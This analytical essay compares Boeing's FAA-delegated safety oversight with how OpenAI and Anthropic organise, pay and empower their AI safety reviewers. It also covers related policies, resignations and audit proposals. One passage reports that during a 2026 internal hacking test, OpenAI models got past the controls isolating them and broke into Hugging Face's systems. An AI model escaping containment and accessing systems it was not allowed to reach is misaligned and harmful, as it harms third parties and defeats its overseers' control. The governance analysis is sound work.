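| Line to the board | The safety chief answers to a board committee | A board committee can demand reports and halt releases | The board receives every Risk Report and quarterly updates on suspected violations |
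| Channel for dissent | Speak Up, an ombudsperson, and a legal right to talk to the FAA | A policy for raising concerns | Anonymous reports, a choice of recipient, and a promise of protection from retaliation |
| Outside authority | The FAA can refuse certificates or suspend the ODA | No license that a US regulator could withdraw | No license that a US regulator could withdraw |

Pay is the largest gap in what the Boeing case can tell AI companies. AI company employees often hold stock in their employer, so a safety reviewer may lose money when a delay hurts the company, whoever writes her appraisal. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up his equity to leave Anthropic in September.

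Under Anthropic's policy, neither the outsiders it hires to review its Risk Reports nor anyone above them in their own reporting chain may have a financial interest in the company. The policy has no such rule for the employees who draft and approve the reports. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a chief executive, but Anthropic could pay a small group of internal reviewers entirely in cash.

Computing power is to an AI safety team roughly what test hours were to Boeing's engineers. Evaluators need it to test a model properly, and the people who train models always want more of it. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models requires about 20 percent extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI agreed to use that extra computing after a serious incident. It would be more useful to know whether a safety team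 could have obtained it a month earlier. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reserves a fixed share of computing for reviewers in its published rules.

Anthropic's written rules for handling dissent are better than Boeing's in one respect. An employee can raise a concern with an executive who does not work for the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a complaint about the officer goes to at least one member of the board. Boeing's ombudsperson reports to the safety chief, whose office may be the subject of the complaint. Anthropic also promises to show each unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to hide an awkward finding.

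But both AI companies set up these channels mainly for violations of their own policies. If an evaluator thinks a model is too dangerous to release but agrees that everyone followed the procedure, she has no violation to report. Boeing engineers who doubted MCAS were in much the same position when colleagues answered that it broke no requirement.

Outside authorities have some influence over AI companies, but none has a role like the FAA's. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI has to give notice before it materially changes the powers of its safety committee, and a state court can settle disputes over the agreement. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine it for refusing, but the company doesn't need approval before release. The US government has also intervened informally. In June 2026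 it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

### Where the comparison fails

AI companies have nothing like the ODA. A Boeing unit member has a legal duty to act for the FAA, but an AI company's evaluator works only for the company. A manager who tells the evaluator to soften a finding may be breaking company policy but is not interfering with a federal function, so the protections that Congress gave unit members in 2020 would not apply. Copying Boeing's organization chart would give evaluators new supervisors, but it would not give them the legal duty that those supervisors are there to protect at Boeing.

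AI companies also lack settled standards to certify against, whereas a Boeing unit member can reject a brake test by citing the rule it fails. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, describes the safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as an aspiration. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability. Anthropic similarly admits in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

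Most serious disputes at an AI company are therefore probably like the hard case in the cockpit sensor example, where the design satisfied every rule but the engineer still thought it unsafe. The decision then depends on judgment, so it matters a great deal who appointed the person who makes it.

The standards that do exist can change quickly because the companies write them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set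 the pace.

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax some safeguards, under conditions, if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. But Boeing has never been allowed to weaken an aircraft's brakes because a rival did. The FAA's rules apply to everyone who wants to sell airliners in the United States, so a manufacturer does not lose sales to a rival that skipped a safety requirement. An AI company cannot get the same protection by changing its own reporting lines.

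OpenAI's framework also fell behind its models. In April 2025 the company expected to update it before any model reached "Critical," the framework's highest danger level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, because of its hacking ability, and still cited the 2025 framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had been working on a new version since at least August, when it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

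Another difference is that safety researchers at AI companies often build what they judge. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both a safety measure and part of building the product, and the specialists who do it may also be the best people to assess whether the model refuses reliably. Boeing has a version of this problem, since one executive's office leads the safety assessments and administers the ODA. But Boeing can still have one engineer design a brake and another review its test. At an AI company, few people outside the team that trained a model may understand its safeguards well enough to review them.

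Finally, an AI model can endanger the public before it is released, unlike an unfinished airliner in a hangar. In a 2026 internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A reviewer who came in just before release, as an aircraft inspector does before delivery, would have been too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down.

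Both companies' rules partly account for this. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and Anthropic's reports cover some models that only its own staff use. But the researchers who decide what to train and where to run it still have the most control over such risks.

### Embedding safety staff or separating them

OpenAI's structure came into dispute in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) concluded that no single team had the whole picture any longer. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of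 safety.

The two accounts agree that separate leaders handle separate risks. The comparison with Boeing depends on whether Jain controls those leaders' pay and assignments, and whether the leaders control their staff's. If both are true, OpenAI has something like Boeing's present engineering function, in which specialists work across products and answer to their own discipline. If the staff answer mainly to product or research managers, OpenAI is closer to Boeing before 2019. OpenAI's statement suggests that Jain controls the leaders' pay and assignments, but it leaves unclear who controls the staff's.

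There is a good case for putting safety staff inside the teams that develop models. Embedded staff see problems while a model is still in training, when it is easiest to change. They can build monitoring into the system, which an outside reviewer could only request. They also learn of decisions that nobody would think to put in a report. At Boeing, the emphasis on independence made some engineers reluctant to discuss compliance with unit members, and an AI company that isolated its safety team could expect the same reluctance.

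The case for separating safety specialists from product teams depends on what happens when an embedded specialist objects. Even if nobody threatens her, an AI researcher who has spent six months on a model, sits with the people who trained it and owns stock in the company has as much reason to accept a reassuring answer as the unit members who dropped their doubts about MCAS.

An AI company could embed the people who design and build safeguards, and keep separate a much smaller group that decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The smaller group would need its own computing allowance, because otherwise a team could avoid an unwelcome test by keeping the machines busy. NASA has a similar arrangement, in which only the engineers who hold technical authority are funded from outside its projects.

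The objection to a separate safety group is that it would fall behind, because AI methods change within months and a reviewer who no longer trains models may soon not know what to look for. Rotating people through the group for a year or two would help, if they did not then return to a manager whose model they had just rejected. OpenAI's advisory group already has one-year terms, but the chief executive appoints and reappoints its members, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with him.

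An evaluator might think that a hacking test has understated a model's ability and want ten more days to repeat it with better tools. At OpenAI, the advisory group can request the extra work, the chief executive can release the model anyway, and the board committee can stop him if it hears about the dispute in time. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer can presumably withhold approval, but the board normally learns of the decision afterward. At both companies, much depends on whether the evaluator's manager passes her request on, a step that was also a weak point at Boeing.

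### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. MPR News published the Associated Press's account as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon told Mills that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

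Senior people at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the technology blogger paddo.

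David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

These are serious complaints from people who saw the work up close, and Coxon suffered consequences for making his. But they describe how the companies behave and are much weaker evidence about where a safety team should report. Coxon helped build models and, according to the published accounts, was not a safety reviewer whom a product manager overruled. Robinson's job was more relevant, but a company can have a bad culture under any reporting structure. Boeing's South Carolina case was better evidence about structure because the FAA alleged both an improper reporting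 line and pressure in the same months.

Amodei's reply points to a limit on what any reporting line can do. Boeing's chief executive needed better reports on safety problems, but Amodei had evidently heard the warning and broadly accepted it. As paddo observed, the disagreement was then not about the facts. A safety team that reports directly to Amodei can tell him little he does not already know about the danger of racing. Only a board, a government or an agreement among competitors could change the decision.

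### Internal audit and delegated review

Published proposals for AI companies have borrowed more from internal audit than from aviation's system of delegated approval. In his 2023 paper *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that each leading developer should have a team that continually assesses the company's risk management, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The team would leave model approval to others and check whether they follow a sound process. It would also give directors an account that management has not edited and give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns.

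Schuett also listed objections to auditors: they slow work down and cost money, there is little empirical evidence that they reduce risk, and they are only as good as their willingness to find fault. Boeing's unannounced factory audits lend some support to the last two objections, because the company has published no findings that would let outsiders judge the audits.

Deborah Raji and colleagues made an earlier proposal in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which draws on aerospace and other industries. Internal auditors would follow a system from its first design and produce documents at each stage, so that a later reader could trace how the company made its decisions. These auditors can see code and data that outsiders cannot, but they also share their employer's interests and blind spots. Tracing decisions this way also depends on complete and accurate records, as the door plug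 accident showed.

Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. About once a year, it commissions outside reviewers to check whether it followed its procedures. They do not assess whether its decisions were right, so a company could pass that review and still release a dangerous model. The external reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports do assess the substance, but Anthropic requires their review only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

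Delegated approval would become relevant if a government began to license models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. A new agency would probably be as short of specialists as the FAA and face the same pressure to let company employees make findings on its behalf.

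If the government gave in and delegated approvals to AI companies' employees, it could sensibly start with the changes Congress made in 2020 and random rechecks of delegates' decisions. But the FAA meant delegation for well-understood items, and nearly everything worth reviewing in AI models is new. Without a written standard, a delegate would be certifying her own opinion, and the government's name on the approval would make that opinion look more reliable than it was.
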